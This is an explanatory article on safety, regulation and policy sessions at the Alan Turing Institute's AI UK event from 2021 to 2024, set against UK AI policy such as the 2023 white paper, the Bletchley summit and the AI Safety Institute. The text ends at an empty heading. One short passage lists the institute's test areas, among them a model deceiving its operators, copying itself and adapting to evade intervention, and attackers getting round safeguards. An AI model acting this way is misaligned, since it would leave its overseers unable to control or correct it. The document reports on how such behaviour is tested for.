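# AI safety, security and policy sessions at AI UK, the Alan Turing Institute's national showcase

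## What AI UK is, and what "safe AI" meant at its first edition in 2021

AI UK is a two-day public event on data science and artificial intelligence. The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for both fields, held it every March from 2021 to 2025, at first online and later in a conference centre in Westminster. Its speakers come from academia, companies and government, and they have discussed how to make AI safe since the first edition.

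The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is a charity with no regulatory powers. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded it in March 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder. These six are still its members, according to the Alan Turing Institute (2024), and its legal purpose is education for the public benefit. It influences policy by giving advice. The institute's *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021) records that more than 85 public bodies had approached its public policy programme by 2021. In May 2020 it issued guidance on explaining AI decisions jointly with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The institute has since narrowed its work. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, reported in its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) that it had closed, spun out or completed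 78 projects to concentrate on defence and national security, the environment and health.

### Format, selection and size

A typical edition has panels and talks on several stages, a hall of research demonstrations, and workshops. The event's producer, Lilian Hughes, described the 2024 edition in *Tldr Special* (2024), an episode of the Alan Turing Institute's podcast. That edition had about 50 sessions, including seven two-hour workshops, which Hughes wanted people to use to solve a problem rather than hold another panel. Anyone may attend, and the 2024 stream was free, but the podcast's host said the audience is mostly researchers and people from business and government. Hughes sees bringing these groups together as the point of the event, since they seldom meet in one place. She cited defence and security as a subject worth discussing in front of people who do not work in it.

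Most sessions end up on YouTube, but the exceptions matter for anyone following policy. The Alan Turing Institute told visitors to the 2025 edition that it would not stream or record a few sessions held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Hughes said she works most closely on the programme with an advisory group of volunteers from inside the Turing, including researchers and business leaders at all levels of seniority. The group discusses what the event should cover, then works with her to decide which ideas are feasible and develop those into sessions. Demonstrations have a separate call for applications. She mentioned no outside committee or government approval, so a safety session is mainly evidence of what people at the Turing thought worth discussing.

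Government priorities still influence the programme. The organisers built the 2021 programme partly around a report by the government's AI advisers, and ART-AI's *Alan Turing Institute’s AI UK 2023*, an advance notice, said the programme would be structured around the priorities of the government's Office for Science and Technology Strategy. Hughes was speaking about 2024, and it is unclear whether the advisory group worked in the same way in 2021.

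Attendance is hard to compare across the years because the published figures count different things. For the first edition, which the news site AIhub covered first-hand in *AI UK* (2021), the Turing counted unique attendees on an online platform. The University of Southampton's *AI UK* (2022) advertised the second as a virtual event, and the audience attended online, although the Alan Turing Institute (2022) filmed most of the speakers in person in London. The third edition was the first with an audience in the room, and the Alan Turing Institute (2023) reported in-person and online numbers separately. For the fourth, dated in the Bayes Centre's *Partner Event*, the Turing's annual report gives a count of countries, while the delegate total comes from a speaker, Lord Sarfraz. The latest figures are undated round numbers on the event's website, the Alan Turing Institute's *The UK’s national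 showcase of data science and artificial intelligence (AI)*.

| Edition | Venue | Published figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 March 2021 | Online | 1,257 attendees from 38 countries; over 100 speakers | Dates: AIhub; figures: Alan Turing Institute, annual report |
| 22–23 March 2022 | Speakers mostly in London, audience online | Over 2,100 attendees from 52 countries; over 200 speakers | Dates: University of Southampton; figures: Alan Turing Institute, annual report |
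| March 2023 | Queen Elizabeth II Centre, London, and online | 1,943 attendees, over 1,300 of them in person; 153 speakers | Alan Turing Institute, annual report |
| 19–20 March 2024 | Queen Elizabeth II Centre and online | Over 1,300 delegates; 28 countries | Dates: Bayes Centre; delegates: Lord Sarfraz; countries: Alan Turing Institute, annual report |
| 17–18 March 2025 | Queen Elizabeth II Centre and online | Over 2,000 attendees; over 150 speakers (rounded, no year stated) | Dates: Alan Turing Institute, visitor information; figures: Alan Turing Institute, event website |

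The apparent drop from 2022 to 2023 is therefore weak evidence of falling interest in the event. Watching from home takes less effort than travelling to Westminster, and the rooms there have limited capacity.

Three public bodies recur in the later programmes, but only the Office for AI existed when the first AI UK opened in 2021. The government set up the Office for AI in 2018 to run AI policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in February 2023, took over that policy and later absorbed the Office for AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025.

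### The 2021 edition and the AI Council's roadmap

The Turing had meant to start AI UK a year earlier. UDRC's *Alan Turing Institute Event on AI* dates the original in-person event to 24 and 25 March 2020, which the institute postponed and then moved online. Bayes Centre's *The Turing Presents* lists standard tickets at £120 and postgraduate tickets at £35, for two stages, roundtables, live demonstrations and a yoga session. The Turing logged more than 13,500 attendances at individual sessions, or about eleven per person.

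Much of the programme came from the *AI Roadmap*, which the AI Council had published that January. The Council was a committee of independent experts advising the government, with the Office for AI as its secretariat. In the UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap* it made 16 recommendations and asked the government to write a national AI strategy. It arranged them under four pillars:

- research, development and innovation, including more public money, access to foreign talent and ambitious "moonshot" programmes;
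- skills and diversity, including a ten-year training programme and basic AI literacy for everyone;
- data, infrastructure and public trust, including better access to data and public scrutiny of automated decisions;
- national, cross-sector adoption, including help for companies and the use of AI in health care, climate policy and defence.

The timing gave the discussion some weight. The UK AI Council's *AI Council Meeting Minutes 11 March 2021* (2021) record that the government had committed to publishing a strategy that year and that officials were still collecting evidence for it. AI UK opened twelve days after that meeting, and the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) followed in September.

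The Turing was not a neutral host. The Council had recommended long-term public funding for the institute, whose director, Adrian Smith, sat on the Council. Several people who discussed the roadmap at AI UK had also helped with it. The chapter titles of the recorded panel, the Alan Turing Institute's *Navigating the AI Council's AI Roadmap*, list Lord Tim Clement-Jones, Fernando Lucini and "Jenny Thompson", probably a mishearing of Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute. The Council thanked both Clement-Jones and Tennison for contributions to its work, so the panel was closer to a presentation by supporters than to an independent review.

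The main surviving record of what the panellists said is a report on the first day by Lucy Smith, editor of AIhub. None of the four pillars is called ethical AI, and the panellists evidently saw this as an omission. They thought that nobody should create AI unless it is ethical and safe, and that this should be the first consideration for anyone who designs, researches, builds or deploys a system. Smith attributed this view to the panel without naming individual speakers.

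Taken literally, the principle would stop a project before anyone had built anything, even if the system would be useful and only slightly unsafe. But Smith reported no test for systems to pass and nobody responsible for applying one. The panellists spent much of the session on other matters, including a long discussion of the shortage of AI skills in universities, companies and the general public. They wanted to educate the public actively, by letting people try AI at their own workplace and then listening to their suggestions.

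The Council had gone further in its roadmap, which called for regulators with enough money and skill to give guidance and oversight, and an independent body to recommend the next steps in governance. It suggested a Public Interest Data Bill that would provide clear transparency about automated decisions, a right for the public to give meaningful input, and the ability to enforce sanctions. It also proposed testing systems first in computer simulations and then in "living laboratories", constrained versions of real environments, so that mistakes would do no harm. One suggested moonshot was a programme to develop methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI", on the grounds that such methods would speed up the use of AI across many sectors. In the roadmap, safety matters largely because public confidence depends on it and adoption depends on public confidence.

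### Goldstaub and Weller on "safe and ethical AI"

The next session on the first day, "Safe and ethical priorities for AI", took up the definition the panel had left open. It began with a conversation between Tabitha Goldstaub, chair of the AI Council and co-founder of the technology company CognitionX, and Adrian Weller, the Turing's programme director for AI. Bayes Centre's *The Turing Lectures* (2021) had advertised a 2 March talk by Goldstaub on the roadmap, with Weller hosting the discussion afterwards.

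Goldstaub began from the difficulty that "ethical AI" is a subjective term, and concluded that a definition has to draw on diverse opinions. While writing the roadmap, she said, the Council had considered four areas under the heading of "safe and ethical AI". AIhub summarised them as follows:

1. *Technical safety.* Designers should build systems that allow the user to make ethical decisions. The systems should be robust, private and transparent.
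2. *Regulation.* Big corporations do not focus on ethical AI unless they have to, so regulation is essential.
3. *Communication.* Somebody has to explain what ethical AI is, and how to develop and deploy it.
4. *The public good.* Should people create only AI that is in the public interest?

Only the first area describes properties of a system. Robustness usually means that the system keeps working in conditions its makers didn't expect, privacy means that it doesn't expose personal data, and transparency means that people can find out how it reaches its results. An engineer can work on all of these, and an outsider can at least partly check them. The user still makes the decision, and in Goldstaub's definition the user is the one acting ethically, with the machine as an aid.

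In the second area, the panel's rule for builders was that nobody should build unsafe AI. Goldstaub's remark about corporations implies that many builders will ignore such a rule unless a law backs it. In AIhub's account, she did not say what the law should contain or whether it should be specific to AI. UK policymakers debated that question over the next four years.

The third area is about the public more than the technology, and the fourth is a question rather than a requirement. AIhub reported no answer to that question, but if the answer is yes, the fourth area is the most radical of the four, because a system can be robust, private, transparent and lawful without serving any public interest.

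Further speakers or topics followed the conversation, but the only source for them is the list of chapter titles in the recording, the Alan Turing Institute's *Safe and Ethical Priorities for AI*. The titles include technical challenges, safety, commercial products, legal issues, implicit biases, robots, "AI prosociality" and social justice, and one question from the audience was about a joint framework. The list shows the range of the session but not the arguments made in it. The Turing counted the session among the most popular at the event, alongside one on modelling climate change and one on algorithmic fairness and diversity.

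The rest of the programme fits the same broad idea of responsible technology. According to the University of Southampton's *Southampton represented at Turing's AI UK 2021* (2021), Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and member of the AI Council, chaired a panel on the skills gap, and the mental health campaigner Ruby Wax moderated one on mental health in lockdown. Mike Wald gave a short talk on using AI to overcome barriers to inclusion. These accounts list advisers and parliamentarians as speakers on policy, but no ministers or officials.

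### Risks from highly capable systems

In 2021, "safe" covered reliability, privacy, openness about how a system works, fairness between groups, legal accountability and service to the public. Existing systems already posed most of the dangers behind this list. For example, the Council warned in the roadmap that automating public services puts the human rights of the poorest people especially at risk. Goldstaub's four areas apply to a system however capable it is, from a tool for sorting job applications to a machine able to outperform its designers.

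No surviving account of the 2021 edition mentions a discussion of risks from highly capable systems, such as people losing control of them or using them to cause mass harm. The subject is also absent from the roadmap and from the eight programme themes in AI4Europe's *The Turing Presents*, which run from climate change and resilience to shocks through to the skills gap. The Council did look decades ahead, but it saw more advanced AI as an opportunity and hoped that British researchers would leap-frog current machine learning. In the roadmap's section on education, it warned of misplaced public fear of AI. Security meant using AI to protect the country, for example by detecting cyber-attacks or making sense of conflicting intelligence. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had a virtual exhibition booth at the event.

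This is decent evidence of what was on the programme, but weaker evidence of what people discussed. Smith covered only one of the two days and picked out what interested her, and a chapter called "Safety" could contain almost anything. Someone may well have raised the subject in answer to a question, as it was already familiar at the Turing. Within the previous year, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had given a public lecture at the institute on how to build AI systems that benefit humans. It drew over 700 attendees, the most of any lecture in that series, and the Council listed Russell among the contributors to its work. Two and a half years after the first AI UK, as the Edinburgh Futures Institute noted at the time, the government announced an international summit on the grave risks of "frontier AI", meaning systems that might greatly surpass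 existing ones.

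## Ministers and the promised white paper: the 2022 and 2023 editions

The second AI UK took place on 22 and 23 March 2022, six months after the government launched the National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021. The first had similarly followed the AI Council's roadmap. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), a written statement to Parliament, lists the strategy's three "pillars": investing in the people, data, computing power and finance that AI depends on; spreading AI across the whole economy; and developing a regulatory framework that is "pro-innovation" and protects the public.

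The third pillar left open how the UK would regulate AI. Since 2018 the policy had been that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own field, for example the Financial Conduct Authority in banking and insurance. In the strategy, the UK Government argued that the risks depend on how people use AI, and that a regulator can respond to a particular harm faster than the country can agree on one regime for every sector. It also admitted that regulators might make contradictory demands or leave some problems uncovered. The three options were to remove rules that hold back innovation, to keep the sector-based approach, or to add principles or rules specific to AI that apply across sectors. The government promised a decision in a white paper, a formal statement of policy, in "early 2022". The trade association techUK (2021) quoted Chris Philp, the technology minister, as saying that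 the government's position would keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum".

The strategy, unlike the roadmap, also briefly discusses the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine with broad, human-like abilities whose aims conflict with those of people. The government wrote that it took this risk seriously and planned to work with defence and national security bodies and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. Neither Philp's speech at AI UK nor AIhub's report on the 2022 edition mentions the subject.

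### Philp's speech in 2022

The government published the full text of Philp's speech, *International collaboration on AI and data governance*. Most of it concerned international research on data, because Philp was introducing two projects of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that commissions research from international teams of experts. The UK, one of the group's founders, had put £1 million into the two projects.

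One project was about data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people who supply it. The researchers consulted more than 50 organisations and worked through three cases: cycling in London, small farms in India and climate migration in Peru. In London, cyclists might pool their data to help decide where to build infrastructure. The Turing led the other project, on "data justice", with 12 partners in low- and middle-income countries. It produced guides for policymakers on protecting communities that AI systems could marginalise.

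Philp then turned to the strategy, and said that good governance would encourage investment and "most importantly, protect the public and our communities". Two pieces of work were already under way. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had published a roadmap for AI assurance, in which a third party checks whether a system is safe, fair and lawful through audits, impact assessments or certificates. Philp saw assurance as a way to make AI trustworthy and as a future industry worth billions of pounds. The Turing was also leading a pilot of the AI Standards Hub with the National Physical Laboratory and the British Standards Institution.

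The white paper, originally due in early 2022, was late. Philp promised it for "later this year" without mentioning the original date. He described it only as giving more detail on the UK's approach to international AI governance, although the strategy had also promised a position on regulating AI within the UK.

The funding Philp announced was for research. He opened a second call for the Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, with up to £20 million available over two rounds. The government had by then awarded 25 Turing AI Fellowships, including five in the world-leading category. Philp announced no new obligations for companies that make or use AI.

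### The Office for AI and the Standards Hub

Sana Khareghani of the Office for AI discussed governance more fully at a breakfast session with Tabitha Goldstaub and Sara El-Hanfy. According to AIhub, Khareghani rejected the idea that regulation will stifle innovation and said the right governance allows AI to flourish, because users can trust that their tools are effective and legal. She too expected the white paper later that year.

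This position is compatible with Philp's wish for minimal intervention. Khareghani counted technical standards, algorithmic transparency, audits and certification as governance, alongside regulation, and a government can promote the first four while passing hardly any law. The rest of the session was a progress report on the strategy, including postgraduate conversion courses, efforts to spread AI beyond London and the South East, and a planned online map of UK companies, funders and universities working on AI.

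The team building the AI Standards Hub explained its work in a separate session. A standard is an agreed specification for a product or process. International standards cover paper sizes, digital file formats and the safety of electrical equipment, for example. Standards let products from different makers work together and make trade easier, and they can set a level of quality or safety. They are usually voluntary, but the government noted in the strategy that a standard can give companies a recognised way of complying with a law, so a document that begins as industry advice may gain some legal weight. One standard then in preparation, ISO/IEC 42001, was meant to help organisations manage their development or use of AI responsibly.

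The government had proposed the Hub to increase British influence over such documents, which international bodies write mostly through committees of industry experts. At the time of AI UK 2022 it had not yet done anything in public. The team planned four activities, joined by a website:

- an "observatory", or searchable database of standards relevant to AI;
- tools to bring together the people and organisations with an interest in them;
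- education, training and professional development;
- research, for example into subjects that no standard yet covers.

AIhub also covered a conversation with Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, about data in the pandemic. He said the UK had lacked data at the start, and that anyone preparing for another risk should ask who is collecting the data, whether it reaches the people who need it and which systems have to work together. His advice concerned using data to manage risks in general, and AIhub reported no comments from him on the dangers of AI itself.

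### The 2023 edition, after ChatGPT

No white paper appeared in 2022. That July, the UK Government published a shorter policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), which proposed principles for all sectors without putting them into law "in the first instance". In November, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. The advance page for *A Turing AI UK Fringe Event* (2023), a discussion of language models on 30 March, cited reports that ChatGPT had gained over 100 million active users within two months.

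The third AI UK took place on 21 and 22 March 2023. The Bayes Centre advertised Paul Scully, by then the technology minister, as one of the event's speakers on how academia, industry and government were using data science, but no known transcript or report confirms that he spoke. That spring, in a written parliamentary answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023), he discussed an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest experiments. He said industry should have a voice in the debate, praised the British company DeepMind for responsible innovation, and noted doubts about whether some of the letter's signatures were genuine.

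The Alan Turing Institute's *Explore the AI UK 2023 stages* lists a session called "ChatGPT: Friend or foe?". This was almost certainly the talk by Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, that CAISS (2023) described on a blog hosted by Lancaster University. The blog's account is vivid but rough, for example giving the attendance as around 3,000, about 50% more than the Turing counted.

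Marcus granted that ChatGPT was the most advanced and reliable system of its kind so far, with good guardrails that would make it refuse to write an article on the benefits of eating glass. He also said it was fluent and useful to programmers, who could take code that was 30% correct and fix the rest. But it made things up and supplied references for them, and Marcus thought it was an illusion that more data would fix this. He said that the system still did not understand the rules of chess after eight million games, and argued that systems of this type memorise situations and fail in those outside their training data.

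Marcus worried mostly about how people would use such a tool. Troll farms, organisations that run large numbers of fake accounts, could put out millions of false posts a day, and he was concerned about the 2024 American presidential election. Criminals were already using language models in credit card scams and in phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money.

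The talk also raised a possible remedy, which CAISS recorded as a question about whether society should treat large language models like new drugs, with controlled releases and a pause for a safety check. The comparison is appealing because an untested drug and an untested model can both reach millions of people before anyone knows the side effects. But it is hard to apply, because a drug has a stated use and a trial can measure whether it works for that use, whereas people ask a chatbot for almost anything. The suggestion was still more specific than the 2021 panel's rule that nobody should build unsafe AI, because it identified when somebody could stop a release.

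Much less is known about "Legal perspective on the use and misuse of foundation models", for which the Turing's list gives no speakers or summary. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. A month later, outside AI UK, Adrian Weller of the Turing was due to chair a panel on how to regulate these models and whether the UK could improve on the European Union's proposed AI Act, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Panel event at the British Library* (2023). The legal scholar Lilian Edwards was to open it.

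Regulation seems to have been a bigger topic at AI UK than these two sessions suggest. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Reflections from The Alan Turing Institute's AI UK* (2023) lists AI governance and regulation among the main topics over the two days. Ed Morrow attended many of the talks on risk and governance for the foundation, a safety charity and partner of the Turing. He warned afterwards that people could rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer spot its errors. The Turing also launched a new strategy at the event. Research Professional News reported that the institute presented it as a response to the sharp rise in computing power and to models such as ChatGPT, and wanted it to address the risks of AI.

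### The white paper of March 2023

The government published the white paper on 29 March 2023, a week after AI UK closed. Its central proposal, in the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), was a set of five principles for every sector:

1. *Safety, security and robustness.* A system should work reliably and resist attack, and those responsible for it should keep checking for risks.
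2. *Appropriate transparency and explainability.* People should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a suitable degree, how the system reaches its decisions.
3. *Fairness.* A system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
4. *Accountability and governance.* It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
5. *Contestability and redress.* People should have a way to challenge a harmful decision.

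The first two items cover much of what Goldstaub called technical safety in 2021. Nothing on the list corresponds to her question of whether people should create only AI that serves the public interest.

Existing regulators would apply the principles, each in its own field, with no new AI regulator. The government wanted them to focus on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself. A chatbot that summarises an article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice, so the rules should differ. This approach is close to the opposite of drug regulation, in which a regulator examines the product before anyone may use it.

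The principles would have no legal force at first. The government argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and slow its own response to changes in the technology. It expected to place a legal duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement worked. The government had in effect combined the second and third options in the strategy, keeping the sector-based approach and adding principles across sectors.

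Central government officials would help regulators by monitoring how the framework was working, assessing risks across the economy and looking out for new ones. They would also support a "sandbox", a scheme recommended by Vallance in which companies develop products with regulators' advice. In *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, the science and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), presented these plans to Parliament as a balance between rigid regulation and no intervention. She also announced a taskforce on foundation models, whose stated purpose was to build British capability in them.

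### Legal gaps and weak powers

Donelan said businesses had broadly welcomed the plan in its 2022 form. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023) noted that the Public Law Project, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Statistical Society had all, in their early reactions, criticised the plan's lack of ambition to some degree. *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, a submission by academics to the government's consultation, disputed that the principles were clear or would improve on the existing "complex patchwork" of law.

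The most detailed objection came in July 2023 from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. Its *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) makes 18 recommendations and bases its case against the white paper on two problems.

The first is coverage, because a plan that relies on existing regulators works only where there is one, and the government had not explained how the principles would apply elsewhere. UKTN's *UK AI regulation has ‘significant gaps’* (2023) gives recruitment, policing and parts of the private sector as the institute's examples. If a company uses a biased program to sift job applications, equality and data protection law still apply, but a rejected applicant may not know that a program made the decision, and going to court can cost more than most people can afford. The institute suggested an AI ombudsman to handle such complaints. It also feared that a data protection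 bill then before Parliament would weaken the law on which the plan relied. Donelan had said that the bill would replace a general prohibition on fully automated decisions with a right to specific safeguards.

The second problem is that regulators' powers differ greatly, and the institute concluded that many would be unable to make companies follow all five principles. It recommended a legal duty, a common set of powers, much more money for regulators and compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models. In a national survey it had run with the Turing, 62% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

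The government had already answered part of the institute's objection. Donelan wrote in the white paper that legislating too early would burden businesses, and the government could still introduce the duty on regulators if the voluntary arrangement failed. But the institute's objection still stood in two respects, because a duty to consider the principles would not give a regulator any new power over a company or create a regulator where none existed.

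The government changed its approach more in response to foundation models than to criticism of its principles. By July, the institute reported, the taskforce had £100 million, the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair and a mandate to "lead vital AI safety research". It was also taking over the advisory role of the AI Council, which the government had disbanded. In February 2024, the UK Government formally responded to the consultation and still defended its approach as agile. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited it with strengthening an "initially light-touch approach" as general-purpose AI emerged.

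## The 2024 edition: safety and regulation after the Bletchley summit

When the fourth AI UK opened on 19 March 2024, the white paper was almost a year old and no longer covered all of the government's AI policy. The government had since hosted an international summit on the most advanced models, founded an institute to test them and accepted that their developers would eventually need binding rules.

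### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused on frontier AI, which the UK Government defined as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising AI's opportunities and risks and the need to work together on the safety of the most powerful systems.

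The summit also had more practical results. Seven leading AI companies published their safety policies beforehand at Donelan's request. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed that both should help test new models before and after release. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, to chair an international report on the science of AI safety. South Korea agreed to co-host the next summit, and France to host the one after.

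AISI followed the government's taskforce on foundation models, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its mission, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would carry out safety research and share information between companies, governments and the public, but its first function was to test advanced models. The early tests were to cover four areas:

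- *Misuse.* Could a model help someone commit cyber-crime, make a biological or chemical weapon, or run a large disinformation campaign?
- *Effects on society.* Is it biased or manipulative, and does it harm privacy or trust in institutions?
- *Safeguards.* How easily can an attacker get round the protections built into the system?
- *Loss of control.* Can it deceive the people operating it, copy itself, or adapt when they try to intervene?

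AISI is not a regulator and would have no say over whether a company released a model. It would also not declare any model safe, because the available tests might not justify that verdict. Its access to models depended on voluntary pledges by the companies. The talk on ChatGPT at AI UK 2023 had raised the idea of treating language models like new drugs. AISI was a public body that could examine models in a similar way, but it could not refuse to approve them.

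### The February response

On 6 February 2024, six weeks before AI UK, the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. It kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators, and still declined to place a legal duty on those regulators. It offered them £10 million to build their expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. A further £80 million would pay for nine research hubs.

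More importantly, the government now made an exception to the white paper's premise that risk depends on how people use AI. It still accepted the premise for the large majority of systems, but no longer for the most capable general-purpose models. A flaw in one such model can cause harm in several sectors at once, no single regulator is responsible for the model, and the organisations using it may struggle to find the flaw.

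It illustrated the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a foreign developer's foundation model. The model was trained on biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. The law usually places liability on the last company in the chain, here the accountancy firm, and only in limited circumstances on the software company. The foreign developer, whose model introduced the bias, may face no consequences.

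The government therefore set out what it called a case for future binding measures, which would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Officials might decide which models counted by combining the computing power used in training with scores on tests of risky capabilities, and adjust the thresholds as the technology changed. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks formally, or act against misuse and unfair bias. The government also asked at what stage it could be necessary to pause a model's development, and left the question open.

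The government said that every country would ultimately need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured", but it did not promise to legislate soon. It said ministers would first have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that they could not rely on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. They would also have to be confident that a law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

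There is a reasonable argument for waiting, since a law written too early may target the wrong risk or become outdated. But the conditions for legislating are demanding, and the clearest proof that a voluntary measure has failed may be the harm it should have prevented. The government also gave an argument against these conditions when it warned that commercial incentives may not match the public good and that voluntary arrangements become harder to manage as more firms build powerful models.

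Thomas and Krook reacted from inside the Turing that week in *What does the government’s white paper consultation response mean*. They noted that the response gave the government's first thinking on binding rules for developers but made no short-term commitment, and they saw it as adding detail to the white paper rather than changing course. They welcomed the money for regulators but thought it too little for the whole system. They also wanted the government to take a "robust and precautionary approach" to present risks, not just study them in preparation for a later law.

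The new government kept its predecessor's idea of a narrow law. In November 2024, a minister told the House of Lords that new legislation would apply to the "small number of developers of the most far-reaching AI models", according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Existing regulators would continue to oversee individual sectors.

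### The Turing at the AI Fringe

On 2 November 2023, while ministers met at Bletchley, the Turing helped run a public event at Queen Mary University of London with the university, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI and the Big Innovation Centre. The event was part of the AI Fringe, a week of events held alongside the summit, rather than AI UK. The organisers wanted to examine frontier AI from several disciplines and parts of the world, with an emphasis on equity, according to the AI Standards Hub's *AI at a turning point* (2023).

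Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO opened the day with a talk on ethics, rights and social justice. Panels followed on children's rights and global data justice. The AI Standards Hub's panel covered foundation models and how to represent the interests of affected communities around the world when experts write standards and evaluation methods. Its advertised speakers included Chiara Giovanni of the consumer body ANEC and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European standards committee on AI. Two days earlier, the Hub had curated another Fringe panel, which also covered frontier safety and is described in its *Standards for responsible AI (AI Fringe)* (2023).

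The best-documented session launched eight workbooks to help public bodies use AI ethically. Queen Mary University of London's *AI at a Turning Point* (2023) reports Claire Lesko of the Equality and Human Rights Commission as saying that some local authorities did not at first realise AI was in use within their remit. Her colleague Robert Bancroft said that public bodies mostly consider equality as part of their data protection impact assessments, the reviews they carry out before risky uses of personal data. Weakening the rules on those assessments would therefore also weaken checks for discrimination. He also thought regulators lacked the resources to keep up with private companies.

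These problems are very different from a model deceiving its operators. A council that does not know it is using AI cannot check the results, however basic the system is. The evidence gives no reason to choose between the two concerns, because solving one does little for the other. Councils would not learn from AISI's tests what software they had bought, and a workbook written for them would not show whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

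The workbook team took its programme to AI UK the following March, with a planned workshop called "AI Ethics for the Public Sector: A Café Dialogue". The room held 49 people, and the organisers did not record workshops.

### What was on the programme in March 2024

The programme from the Alan Turing Institute (2024) included five sessions on safety, regulation or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one keynote. Their times did not overlap, so a visitor could have attended all six.

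| Session | Time | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Is AGI Really Imminent? | 19 March, 11:00–11:50 | Research |
| Advancing AI Safety: Standards and International Cooperation | 19 March, 13:30–14:20 | Research |
| Keynote: Angela McLean | 19 March, 16:00–17:00 | Conversation, with a broadcast to the other two stages |
| Safety First: AI Innovation and Deployment | 20 March, 10:00–10:50 | Future |
| AI Regulation: National and International Approaches | 20 March, 13:30–14:55 | Conversation |
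| Mind the Regulatory Gap: Data Protection and AI | 20 March, 14:55–15:20 | Conversation |

McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, is the only speaker named. The programme gives only a title, time and stage for the other five sessions, and no known written report names their speakers or describes the discussions. Video may provide more detail, as Smith (2024) reports in *AI UK 2024 conference recordings now available to watch* that recordings of many sessions were on YouTube by July.

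Even for McLean, the sources show only that she was due to speak. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI UK 2024 Speaker Logistics* (2024) uses her name in an example of how to label a slide file, which suggests that the organisers expected her shortly before the event, but neither it nor the announcement gives a subject for her talk. The organisers gave her an hour, with nothing else scheduled on any stage. Her predecessor as chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, talked about data in the pandemic at AI UK in 2022, so McLean's subject need not have been the dangers of AI.

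No known source records anyone from AISI or DSIT speaking, but this is weak evidence that they didn't, because the programme names hardly anybody. Other departments did take part. In the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics' *Our AI UK 2024 Top Picks* (2024), staff who attended listed Lucy Chappell of the Department of Health and Social Care on a panel about detecting disease, and Steven Meers of the Ministry of Defence in a session on military AI. None of the eight staff members who described their favourite part of the event chose any of the five sessions on safety, AGI or regulation.

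The policy background to these sessions is clearer than what their speakers said. The government's February response defined AGI as a theoretical form of AI that would match or exceed humans at most economically valuable work. Some companies thought they could build it within twenty years, while other experts thought it would take many decades, if it ever happened. "Is AGI Really Imminent?" was therefore an open question in March 2024. The title sounds sceptical, but it does not show how the speakers answered. The programme had a second discussion of AGI that afternoon, at a "Long Table" on the ground floor.

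Standards and international cooperation soon became a larger part of AISI's work. In a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, the government said that the British and American safety institutes would work together on international standards for safety testing. Two months after AI UK, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes and to align their research, standards and testing, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes should contribute to international standards because they have technical experts, international contacts and the government authority to bring people together. A public institute with its own test results could also give governments more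 influence over those standards.

The session on regulation lasted 85 minutes, as long as any on the three main stages. In December 2023, the European Union had reached political agreement on its AI Act, which sets binding rules across sectors. The UK had so far declined to set such rules. A shorter session on data protection followed immediately, but it is unknown whether the speakers discussed the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection to the data protection bill. The only surviving written record of "Safety First: AI Innovation and Deployment" is its title, which could cover almost any kind of AI.

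### Present harms and frontier risk

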